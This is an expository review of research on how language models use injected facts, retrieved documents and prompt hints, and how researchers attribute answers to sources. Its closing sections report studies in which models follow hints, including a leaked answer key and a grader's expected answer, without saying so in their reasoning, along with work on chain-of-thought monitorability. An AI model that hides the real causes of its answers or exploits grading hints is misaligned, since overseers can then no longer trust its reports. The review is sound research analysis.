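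Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that supplying correct facts can make performance worse than supplying none. However, when they simply appended the facts a question needed, the pass rate never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The clear drops came from other methods, such as external memory, which lowered Llama-3.2 11B's pass rate in mathematics from 34.8 to 20.3 percent. External memory also changes how the model works through a question, so the facts themselves may not have caused the drop.

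The pass rate also depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned for longer about mathematics questions with appended facts, its share of correct answers rose from 57.6 to 75.6 percent, but the share of responses whose reasoning covered every required fact fell from 66.8 to 19.3 percent. The model may have reached the answers another way, or it may have left steps out of the text that a second language model judged. A model may therefore have used a fact that its written reasoning omits.

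### Adding more facts

In practice, a prompt often contains many facts that have nothing to do with the question. Feng and colleagues imitated this by pooling the missing facts from 10, 100 or 500 questions. These are the pass rates on the Wikidata questions, in percent:

| Model and method | 1 question | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, appended | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, appended | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
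| Qwen3-8B, longer thinking | 73.6 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, external memory | 7.9 | 9.6 | 17.4 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, appended | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| o4-mini, longer thinking | 79.6 | 80.3 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The right facts were still in the prompt, but the Qwen3 models used them less successfully as the pool of facts grew. The GPT models hardly changed, so the decline isn't inevitable. It could come from irrelevant facts competing for attention or from a longer prompt. Replacing the extra facts with filler text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

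Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found a similar decline in a system that retrieves facts at each step. On their benchmark of 3,100 questions, GPT-4o using their method answered 73.7 percent correctly with one edited fact and 40.7 percent with all the edits. Part of this decline may have occurred because the system retrieved the wrong facts, so the model never saw the right ones.

### Facts not adopted and facts used badly

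Feng and colleagues looked for the first required fact missing from each chain of reasoning. These facts made up 7.9 to 14.6 percent of all required facts, depending on the subject. Another 7.6 to 32.2 percent were missing after an earlier failure. For example, if a prompt says that Nintendo is in Toronto but the model still places it in Kyoto, the fact that Toronto is in Canada is no longer relevant to the model's reasoning. The model may leave that fact out even though it can recall it. Most of the missing facts in such a chain may therefore result from one mistake.

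Some responses included every fact but still gave the wrong answer. In programming, 77.0 percent of o4-mini's responses used all the required facts, but only 40.6 percent also passed the tests. However, a program counted as using the facts if it called the required functions with valid arguments, and such a program can fail for many unrelated reasons. The Wikidata questions are a better test of drawing consequences from a fact, and the gap there was small. Of Qwen3-4B's responses with appended facts, 82.6 percent included every fact and 80.5 percent also had the right answer, so this model usually reached the right conclusion once it had written the facts into its reasoning.

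Some right answers came from reasoning that lacked the required facts. With appended facts, Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0 percent of the Wikidata questions correctly, but only 13.2 percent of its responses covered every required fact. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of these answers were coincidences, for example when a former president's spouse was born in the same place as the current president's. Xu and colleagues report a wider gap. With their method, Qwen2-7B gave the right final answer 70.4 percent of the time on their benchmark with one edit, but only 32.4 percent of its intermediate answers were right.

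Xu and colleagues attribute most errors to models relying on the wrong source, but their remedy does not clearly address this. When an intermediate answer seems unrelated to its question, their method has the model estimate how likely the answer is to be true. If the estimate is high, the method treats the case as a conflict and uses the answer from the model's memory. Yet the benchmark's conflict questions require the model to override its memory. A separate part of the method corrects faults such as skipped steps and repeated questions. For GPT-3.5 with one edit, this part alone raised accuracy from 59.1 to 63.6 percent, slightly more than the 63.2 percent from the rule about sources alone. The overall improvement therefore doesn't show that the model learned to rely on the injected facts.

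A model's memory may also interfere without directly supplying the wrong answer. The nine models in *MemoReason* also did worse on reasoning questions about invented subjects, but only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of their wrong answers matched the answer for the original document, which had real names and numbers. The share may be this low partly because a document whose names and numbers are all invented contains few cues for recalling the original. When the experimenters replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. The low point is consistent with the models recalling facts about the remaining real names that conflict with the document.

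### Separating the plan from the facts

A model can find the country of Nintendo's headquarters by first finding the city and then its country. These steps are the same whether the city is Kyoto or Toronto. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, tested whether models keep to the same steps when someone changes a fact through in-context knowledge editing, which supplies the changed fact as text instead of altering the model's weights.

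They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 300 multi-step questions before and after editing the relevant facts. They tested three in-context methods, which insert the edited facts as the model works through its reasoning, and one method that edits the weights. Another model then labeled the relation used at each step, such as "headquarters city" or "country". They compared the two lists of relations in order:

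similarity = sum of the similarities between matching steps ÷ number of steps in the longer plan

No method scored above 0.65, whereas an unchanged plan would score close to 1. Accuracy also fell sharply, and methods that preserved the plan better tended to be more accurate.

In one example, the edited facts were that the Hong Kong politician Regina Ip chaired the Palestine Liberation Organization and that she was a basketball player. The model had to give the chair's occupation. Using one of the in-context methods, it correctly combined the edited facts to reach "basketball player", but then rejected one of them, saying that the chair was actually Mahmoud Abbas, and gave a wrong final answer. Rejecting a false statement might be sensible outside a test that requires accepting it.

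The similarity score can exaggerate how much a plan has changed. Suppose the original plan is "find the city, find the country", and after the edit the model also checks between these steps whether Nintendo moved. The first steps match and score 1. The second steps, "find the country" and the check, might score 0.2. The third step has no counterpart in the original plan, so it adds 0. The average is 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.4, although the model carried out both original steps. Two runs with the same unedited facts might also differ, so the score between them would be a better baseline than a perfect 1.

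Wang and colleagues' own method, DecKER, has the model write the plan before it sees any edited facts:

1. The model writes the steps with blanks for anything the question does not state. For Nintendo, the plan would be "Nintendo's headquarters is in [city]. [city] is in [country]."
2. For each blank, a program searches the edited facts for a match. It uses the search scores to decide whether an edit applies, and asks the model when the scores disagree.
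3. If an edit applies, the program writes the new fact into the blank, here "Toronto". Otherwise the model fills the blank from memory, here "Canada".

A fuller version generates six plans, discards the three with the lowest model confidence, and chooses among the completed plans by checking whether each entry is the right type.

On 3,000 questions with edited facts, this version gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an accuracy of 59.0 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the best other text-only method and 54.3 percent for a method that searches a graph of facts. But with Qwen2.5-7B on a different dataset, DecKER scored 70.8 percent, below a rival method's 74.5 percent.

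DecKER is designed to keep its plan the same after an edit, so a perfect similarity score for the plan is not evidence about the model. The method also avoids the conflict instead of resolving it. The model doesn't have to accept that Nintendo moved to Toronto, because the program inserts the city and the model only has to name the country Toronto is in. But the answer is much easier to trace, because the program records exactly where the injected fact entered the reasoning, which an ordinary prompt doesn't reveal.

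### Placing facts in the thinking text

An experimenter can insert a fact at the start of a model's chain of thought (its thinking text), as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares this method, called Passage Injection, with placing the same passages in the prompt. A search system supplied five passages for each question. Passage Injection also adds a short instruction on how to use the passages, so the researchers also tested the instruction with the passages left in the prompt. The table gives average scores on four sets of factual questions, based on how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

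| Model | Passages in the prompt | Only the instruction in the thinking text | Passages in the thinking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.6 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.8 |

Moving the passages gave the best average for every model. But the instruction alone produced more than three-quarters of the improvement in three of the four models. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose improvement depended on moving the passages.

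Other tests suggest that the models weren't simply making more use of what they read. When Tang and colleagues supplied only passages that contained the right answer, moving them from the prompt into the thinking text helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. Moving passages with a false answer made the models more accurate, which means the models followed those passages less often. In one example, a passage placed Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeated this error when the passage was in the prompt but corrected it when the passage was in the thinking text.

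He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SenTSR-Bench*, used the thinking text to combine two models. A small specialist model, trained on measurements such as machine vibration and temperature, wrote an analysis, which they inserted into the thinking text of a general model. They tried three placements:

- **Early:** The specialist's analysis comes at the start, followed by a sentence prompting the general model to reflect on it.
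- **Middle:** The general model drafts its reasoning and rates its confidence in each sentence. The specialist checks the least certain one, and the general model resumes from there with the specialist's comments.
- **Late:** The specialist criticizes the complete draft, and the general model revises its conclusion.

On two public collections of questions, Claude 3.7 scored 66.5 percent when given the measurements as text. Placing the analysis early raised the score to 71.5 percent, compared with 71.0 for late placement and 70.3 for middle placement. The three placements ranked the same when Claude was given the measurements as a graph, with early placement scoring 73.6 percent. The early analysis was the farthest from the final answer, so closeness to the answer can't explain its advantage.

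However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the inserted text also differed between placements. He and colleagues suggest that early placement worked best because the specialist had to write only a short analysis, a task close to its training. The other placements required it to read and correct long reasoning, which it had not learned to do.

They also gave general models the same specialist analysis in the prompt, where it consistently helped less than in the thinking text. This is better evidence that placement matters, but the thinking-text version also included the sentence prompting reflection. When outsiders could not write in a model's thinking text, the researchers used an instruction that imitated doing so, so "injection" covers two different methods.

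The general model did more than repeat the specialist's answers. On He and colleagues' own benchmark of machine faults, Claude 3.7 scored 53.1 percent alone, the specialist scored 55.1 percent, and the two together scored 65.0 percent. Removing the original measurements from the general model's input reduced the benefit, so the model was also using those measurements directly.

### Testing whether the fact was used

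Accuracy alone cannot show whether a fact in the thinking text steered the reasoning. Moving a sentence there may make it easier to retrieve, as when Karim and colleagues restored lost values by repeating them near the question. It may also lead the model to check its work or make it more likely to reject the sentence.

One way to separate these effects is to change only the city, keeping the sentence's length and position the same. With "Nintendo moved to Toronto", the answer should be Canada, and with Lyon in place of Toronto, it should be France. Testing both versions in the prompt and in the thinking text would show where the answer follows the city more reliably. Mentioning each city only in passing would control for loose association. If moving the sentence raised accuracy on other questions but the country followed the city no more often, the gain probably wouldn't come from better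 use of the fact.

In an open model, researchers could also use activation patching, copying the activations at the city's position from the Lyon run into the Toronto run. If the answer changed from Canada to France, those activations carried information about the city that the model used to find the country. To check that the patch had not just copied a finished answer, they could repeat it with a different question, such as which language people speak in the headquarters city. The same activations should change that answer from English to French.

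## A retrieved document the model may already know

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. RAG is useful partly because people can check an answer against the documents. But much of what a search returns, such as Wikipedia pages, may also be in the model's training data. If a user asks for the capital of Germany and the search returns a page with the answer, the model will answer "Berlin" whether or not it uses the page.

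The answer cannot show whether the model used the retrieved document or its memory, unlike in the example of the false statement about Poland's capital. As in the refund example, deleting the text may not show this either, because the model could then answer from memory.

Changing the city on the page to "Bonn" is more informative. If the answer changes to "Bonn", the page can override the model's memory, so the model probably used the page in the original prompt too. However, the edited page contradicts the model's memory, while the original agreed with it, and a model may process a surprising statement differently from a familiar one.

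### How much the documents add

The same problem affects whole benchmarks. *IRB* (2026) points out that newer models have often memorized benchmark data, which makes it hard to tell whether they are using the retrieved text or recalling the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found many cases where a model answered correctly even though the retrieved text did not contain enough information. Models also frequently gave wrong answers when the text was sufficient.

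A simple check is to ask the same questions without any documents. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) did this with 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The open model Qwen-3 8B answered 58 percent correctly with five retrieved passages and still answered 22 percent correctly with none.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turns this check into a fuller protocol. It puts the same questions to the same model under four conditions:

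- **No evidence:** The model sees only the question.
- **Full context:** The passages it needs are somewhere in a long text.
- **Retrieved evidence:** The model sees the passages that a search selected.
- **Oracle evidence:** The model sees only the passages that annotators marked as necessary.

The protocol then calculates how much of the possible improvement the model achieved:

share recovered = (score in the condition − score with no evidence) ÷ (score with oracle evidence − score with no evidence)

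Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full context and 0.80 with oracle evidence, so their ordinary accuracy is the same. If the first scores 0.10 with no evidence, it has gained 0.50 out of a possible 0.70, or 71 percent. If the second scores 0.50 with no evidence, it has gained only 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, or 33 percent.

Xia applied this to five open models. On synthetic tasks, the models recovered less of the improvement when the evidence was buried in a long text than when it was given alone. On HotpotQA and a similar dataset, they did better with the full context than with retrieved passages.

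The formula is invalid when oracle evidence does not improve the score, as would happen if the model already knew every answer. It therefore cannot help with the question about Berlin. Even when valid, it measures how much the evidence improves scores across a group of questions, and a model could read a document without scoring any higher. Xia describes the protocol as behavioral and does not claim it identifies the computation behind a particular answer.

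### Correct citations and faithful citations

Many RAG systems cite their documents, but a citation doesn't necessarily show where an answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the claim.

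In an example from Wallat and colleagues, one retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model might answer from memory that Berlin is the capital, then cite the first document because it matches the answer. They call this post-rationalization, and the citation is correct but unfaithful. Citing the second document just because it contains the word "Berlin" would be incorrect as well as unfaithful. A reader can catch the incorrect citation by opening the document, but can't tell from a correct citation whether it is faithful.

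In some systems, the citations cannot be faithful. If a program writes the answer first and then runs a separate search for supporting documents, those documents had no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested a more promising design, Cohere's Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. Their test had four steps:

1. They asked a question with five retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited two of the passages.
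2. They took the words that carried the citation, "Carl Weathers", and added them to the end of a document that did not support the claim. In this case, it was a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
4. They checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the same words.

The model cited the Nixon passage along with the two original ones. Across all the questions, it cited 12 percent of altered documents when they were on random subjects, 57 percent when it had judged them relevant but not cited them, and 55 percent when it had cited them for something else. These percentages cover only the 63 to 70 percent of cases in which the new answer repeated the original words.

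The paper's abstract reports that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of deliberately altered documents of one kind that the model cited. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary citations lack faithfulness. A passage about the *Rocky* films that ends with "Carl Weathers" might also look like weak support for the answer, which could explain why the model cited relevant documents much more often than random ones.

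The test shows that matching words can be enough to produce a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have read the answer in the two original passages and then added a third citation by matching words.

A follow-up experiment by Wallat and colleagues provides some evidence against memory as the source. The model produced the original words in 14 to 21 percent of cases when given only the altered document, and in 30 to 43 percent when given documents it had originally cited. If the model had mostly been answering from memory, it should have given much the same answer in both conditions. The result isn't decisive, since a model trained to rely on documents may decline to answer when its only document is irrelevant.

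### Finding the sentences that caused an answer

A model's own citations may be unfaithful, so researchers have looked for ways to determine from the outside which sentences in the prompt influenced its answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this problem context attribution. The paper distinguishes sentences that support a statement from sentences that cause a model to produce it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, context attribution should still find the misread sentence, even though no sentence supports the answer.

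Their method works as follows:

1. They split the context into sentences and record the model's original answer.
2. They delete a random set of sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
3. They run the model on what remains and calculate *p*, the probability that it would produce the original answer word for word.
4. They convert *p* to log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because a straight-line model could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.
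5. They repeat this with other random sets, typically 32 in all, and fit a linear model:

   log-odds of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *wₙvₙ*

   Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was deleted. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's attribution score.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, so 32 runs can be enough for a text of 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples. Usually only a few sentences matter. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, for 95 percent of the model's statements, removing a sentence changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two for six or fewer sentences.

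The method can find sentences with a strong effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a context and the model followed them, the method scored those instructions highest more than 95 percent of the time.

### When either of two sentences is enough

Redundant sentences are harder to score. Suppose a context about a museum contains three sentences:

- **A:** The museum opens at ten.
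- **B:** Visitors can enter from 10 a.m.
- **C:** The café serves soup.

A user asks when the museum opens, and the model answers "ten". In this example, the probability of this answer is 0.9 if the prompt contains sentence A or B, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Sentence C does not affect the probability.

Deleting only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.9. A method that deletes one sentence at a time would therefore give every sentence a score of zero, even though the answer depends entirely on A and B.

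Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes both. Fitting the linear model to all eight combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives A and B a weight of 2.2 each, C a weight of 0, and *b* a value of −1.1.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "ten" | Actual log-odds | Log-odds from the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
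| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

The weights correctly pick out A and B, but they wrongly predict the effect of deleting A from the full text. The linear model predicts that the log-odds would fall from 3.3 to 1.1, but they would not change.

With more copies, even the correct ranking becomes fragile. If *n* sentences each suffice, deleting one matters only when the random deletion also removes all the others, so each receives a weight of 4.4 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.14 for six sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear model may fail in such cases, and suggest testing its predictions on deletions not used to fit it.

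Parametric knowledge acts like another sufficient sentence, except that deleting text can't remove it. If the model already knew the museum's hours, the probability might be 0.9 in every row of the table, and all three weights would be zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret such low scores as a sign that the model used its training instead of the context. But the scores would be the same if the model used sentence A when it was present and relied on its training only when A was deleted.

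### Removing two passages at once

Jain and Vedam looked for this kind of redundancy in real questions. They first changed one passage at a time, preferring passages that the model reported using and that the dataset marks as necessary. Removing the passage reduced Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 58.5 to 28.5 percent. Replacing it with one that did not support the answer reduced accuracy to 27.0 percent, so a shorter prompt can't explain the loss. Adding a second copy of the passage left accuracy at 58.5 percent. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, falling from 69 to 48 percent after a removal.

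They then took 51 questions for which the search had found at least two necessary passages, and removed two of those passages, separately and together. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, removing one passage lowered the score by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

Removing both passages causes a much larger loss than removing either one, but most of the difference comes from averaging. If the first passage were essential for half of the questions and the second for the other half, removing either one would cause half the average loss of removing both, even though the passages were not redundant for any question. When Jain and Vedam compared removing both passages with removing whichever one was more harmful to remove for each question, the extra loss was only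 0.046 on average.

Individual questions give clearer evidence. For 7 of the 51 questions (13.7 percent), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. When asked to identify a series of books, for example, the model still named the right one, *Animorphs*, with either of two passages missing, but named a different series when both were missing. For such questions, testing one passage at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

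### Later attribution methods

A different problem arises when an answer builds on the model's own earlier words. Suppose a document gives a person's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the first already supplies the year.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It takes scores from any existing method that measures how much each earlier piece of text influenced each new piece, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest so that the scores for each new piece add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path of influence and adds up the products.

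For example, the sentence about 1990 might owe 0.9 of its influence to the document and 0.1 to the user's question. The sentence about his age might owe 0.8 to the sentence about 1990 and 0.2 to the question. The document's share of the credit for the age is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the question's share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If a table **A** holds all the direct influences, one formula gives every total at once:

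total influence = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹

Here **I** is the identity matrix, and each higher power adds paths that are one step longer. In tests on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, following these paths made attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40 percent over scoring only the prompt's direct influence. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with methods like ContextCite.

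However, CAGE is poorly suited to detecting recall, because its shares of credit always add up to 1 across the prompt. If a model answered "Berlin" entirely from memory, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the words of the prompt. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that made the answer less likely.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the results so far to choose which set of passages to test next, rather than choosing every deletion at random. It needed up to 30 percent fewer model runs than earlier methods and matched or exceeded their quality. But it still scores passages by how well they support the probability of the original answer, so a model that would give the same answer from memory remains a problem.

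### Comparing activations with and without the document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for changes in the model's activations, whereas the methods discussed so far look for changes in its output. (This is a different team from the Yu and colleagues who rescaled memory heads.) Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), is named after a psychological theory of how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

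1. They put a Wikipedia passage in the prompt, ask the model to continue it, and record the residual stream at the last token in several layers.
2. They run the same request without the passage and record the same activations.
3. They subtract the second set from the first. Using 100 passages, they find the direction **v** along which these differences vary most in each layer.
4. For each passage and layer ℓ, they calculate how far the passage moved the activation along that direction:

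   shift(ℓ) = (**h**(ℓ, with passage) − **h**(ℓ, without passage)) · **v**(ℓ)

5. They train a simple classifier to predict from these shifts, one per layer, whether the passage was in the model's training data.

They tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 passages. The scores are AUCs, the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. CRM scored between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

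The signal was almost absent from the output. Measures of how much the passage changed the model's text and word probabilities had an average AUC of 0.58 on their own, and adding them to the shifts raised the shifts' average AUC by only 0.003.

Yu and colleagues then added random noise to the activations to find out which layers the signal depends on. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise in layer 28 alone lowered the AUC by 0.001, while stronger noise throughout layers 25 to 31 lowered it by 0.021. They infer that the information is spread over many layers, so other layers can make up for the loss of one. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, noise in layers 4 to 8 lowered the AUC from 0.948 to 0.540. But noise in the first eight or nine layers badly damaged the signal in all three models they tested this way. Later layers depend on early ones, so the large effect in Qwen may reflect general damage.

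Activation patching had almost no effect. When the researchers replaced the last token's activation with the one from the run without the passage, the AUC changed by less than 0.01. Unlike the noise, which affected every position, the patch changed only the last one, and the researchers suggest that later layers recovered the information from the others.

Both tests measured whether the classifier could still tell the two kinds of passage apart, not whether the model's answer changed, so they do not show that the signal affects what the model writes.

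### What CRM detects

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that CRM does not identify the source of an individual answer. A model may have seen a passage in training and still read it from the prompt. It may also recall facts while processing a passage it has never seen, since a new article about Germany will probably mention that Berlin is the capital. They propose experiments that force the model to use one source or the other, which would provide correct labels for testing a detector.

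It is also uncertain whether CRM detects training data at all. The passages labeled as training data came from versions of Wikipedia from before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018, so a classifier could rely on differences between older and newer text. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of passages on more similar subjects, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.06, but this control did not match the dates. The models date from 2024, so their training data may well include Wikipedia text from after February 2018. In that case, many of the labels are wrong, and the classifier is separating old passages from newer ones.

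CRM scored 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of book excerpts, but only 0.49 to 0.55 on a third dataset, MIMIR, which is about the same as guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the two groups of documents in MIMIR coming from different collections, and conclude that CRM works only when the groups are otherwise comparable. This explanation is puzzling, because a difference between the collections should make the groups easier for a classifier to tell apart. The failure leaves open the possibility that CRM's success on Wikipedia depends on something other than training data.

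### Testing a probe on the answer alone

Researchers also train probes on activations to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that the documents do not support. *LUMINA*, for example, uses signals of how much a model relied on the context and how much on its internal knowledge. Even when a detector of this kind works well, it may not have found the model's comparison of the answer with the document.

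Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested that conclusion by removing the document. They fed the model prepared answers, some right and some hallucinated, and trained probes on the resulting activations. In one condition, the input contained the question, the document and the answer. In another, it contained only the answer, so the model had nothing to compare it with.

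In the full condition on PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe scored 0.97 out of 1 at picking out its target answers. The answer alone accounted for 80.6 percent of the improvement over the baseline. If the baseline were 0.5, the probe would score about 0.88 without the model seeing the question or the document. Most of what the probe detected was therefore in the answer's wording, although the document added something.

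The result depended on how the wrong answers were made. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, the answer alone did nearly as well as the full prompt, perhaps because the generated answers had a recognizable style. On TruthfulQA, which has short answers written by people and no documents, the answer alone was much less useful. Tests with shuffled labels and with meaningless strings in place of the answers indicated that the signal came from the answers' natural wording, not a simple error in the procedure.

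The experiments on CRM included a similar check. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's final-layer activations for the passage alone, with no comparison between runs with and without the passage. This classifier used thousands of numbers per passage, while CRM used at most a few dozen. Its average AUC was 0.762, compared with 0.836 for CRM, so the passage alone was enough to achieve 78 percent of CRM's margin over guessing. In both Llama models, the classifier did better than CRM.

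## A hint in the question, and what the model says about it

A retrieved document usually supports the right answer, which the model may already know, so it's hard to tell whether the document affected the answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. Suppose a model picks option C for a multiple-choice question, then picks B when an experimenter asks again and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. Only the hint changed, so it probably caused the new answer. The experimenter can then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the professor or presents B as the result of the model's own reasoning. The chain of thought is a self-report, as a citation is, but here researchers know which cause an accurate report should mention.

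### How often models acknowledge a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed these but rarely mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, extended the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

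Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from a general exam and a set of graduate-level science problems.

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint toward one of the three wrong options, which the experimenter picks at random.
3. The experimenter keeps the case only if the answer changed and now matches the hint.
4. A judge, in the main analysis Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the chain of thought treats the hint as a reason for the answer.

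acknowledgment rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

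| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Acknowledged (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

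The overall rate depends on how many of the influenced answers came from each hint. The last two hints produced 59 percent of those answers and had the highest rates. If all five hints were weighted equally, the overall rate would be 63.3 percent.

Some of the "influenced" answers may have changed by chance, since Zhang and colleagues found that even irrelevant text can change a model's answer. Suppose an irrelevant sentence changed 6 percent of answers, spread evenly over the other three options. Then 2 percent of all answers would move to the hinted option by chance, and the model would have no influence from the hint to acknowledge. This hardly matters for the stolen answer key, which changed 54 percent of answers. But the supposed earlier conversation changed only 11 percent, so chance could account for nearly a fifth of its cases and lower its already low acknowledgment rate. A control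 with an equally long hint that named no option would measure how often answers change by chance.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the share in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit. For example, they described the grading scheme in plain English, while Anthropic's hints showed the model Python code. The judging criteria also differed, and the developers may have updated the model between the two studies.

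Young also searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompts asked for one option from a list, and a short reply may give no reasons at all. Evidence of suppression would have to come from answers that give other reasons but leave out the hint.

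### How the judge changes the figures

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4 percent. When a panel of three language models reviewed the cases the program had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgment in 69.7 percent, the figure used in the main analysis.

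The choice of judge matters more for individual models. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked third with Claude as the judge (81.0 percent) but ninth with the program and panel (71.9 percent). Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with Claude (68.3 percent) but first with the program and panel (98.9 percent). *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two judges, which is hard to reconcile with these differences.

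The professor hint caused the largest disagreement. In 883 cases, the program and panel found an acknowledgment and Claude did not; in two cases, Claude found one and they did not. A model might write, "The professor says B, but let me work through it," and then argue for B. The program counts this as an acknowledgment because the professor appears in the text. A stricter judge may reject it because the text presents the argument, not the professor, as the reason for the answer.

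Which standard is better depends on the purpose. A supervisor who only needs a warning that a prompt contains a suspicious hint can count any mention of the hint. Someone who wants to learn from the text why the model answered B needs the stricter standard, because the experiment showed that the argument alone did not lead the model to that answer. But Young did not check any of the judges' labels against human labels, so it is unclear how well Claude applied the stricter standard.

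### Hints the model has to decode

A model can follow a hint like "the answer is B" without writing anything down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests hints that hide the answer in a puzzle, such as an arithmetic expression. If a model can't solve the puzzle without writing out the steps, it has to write them out to use the hint, which makes its use of the hint visible.

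The eleven models rarely followed a hint without mentioning it, even when they could have decoded it silently. So the need to calculate does not fully explain why models write about hints. The paper conjectures that post-training reinforces the habit. If so, different training might weaken it. Also, nobody had asked these models to conceal anything. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

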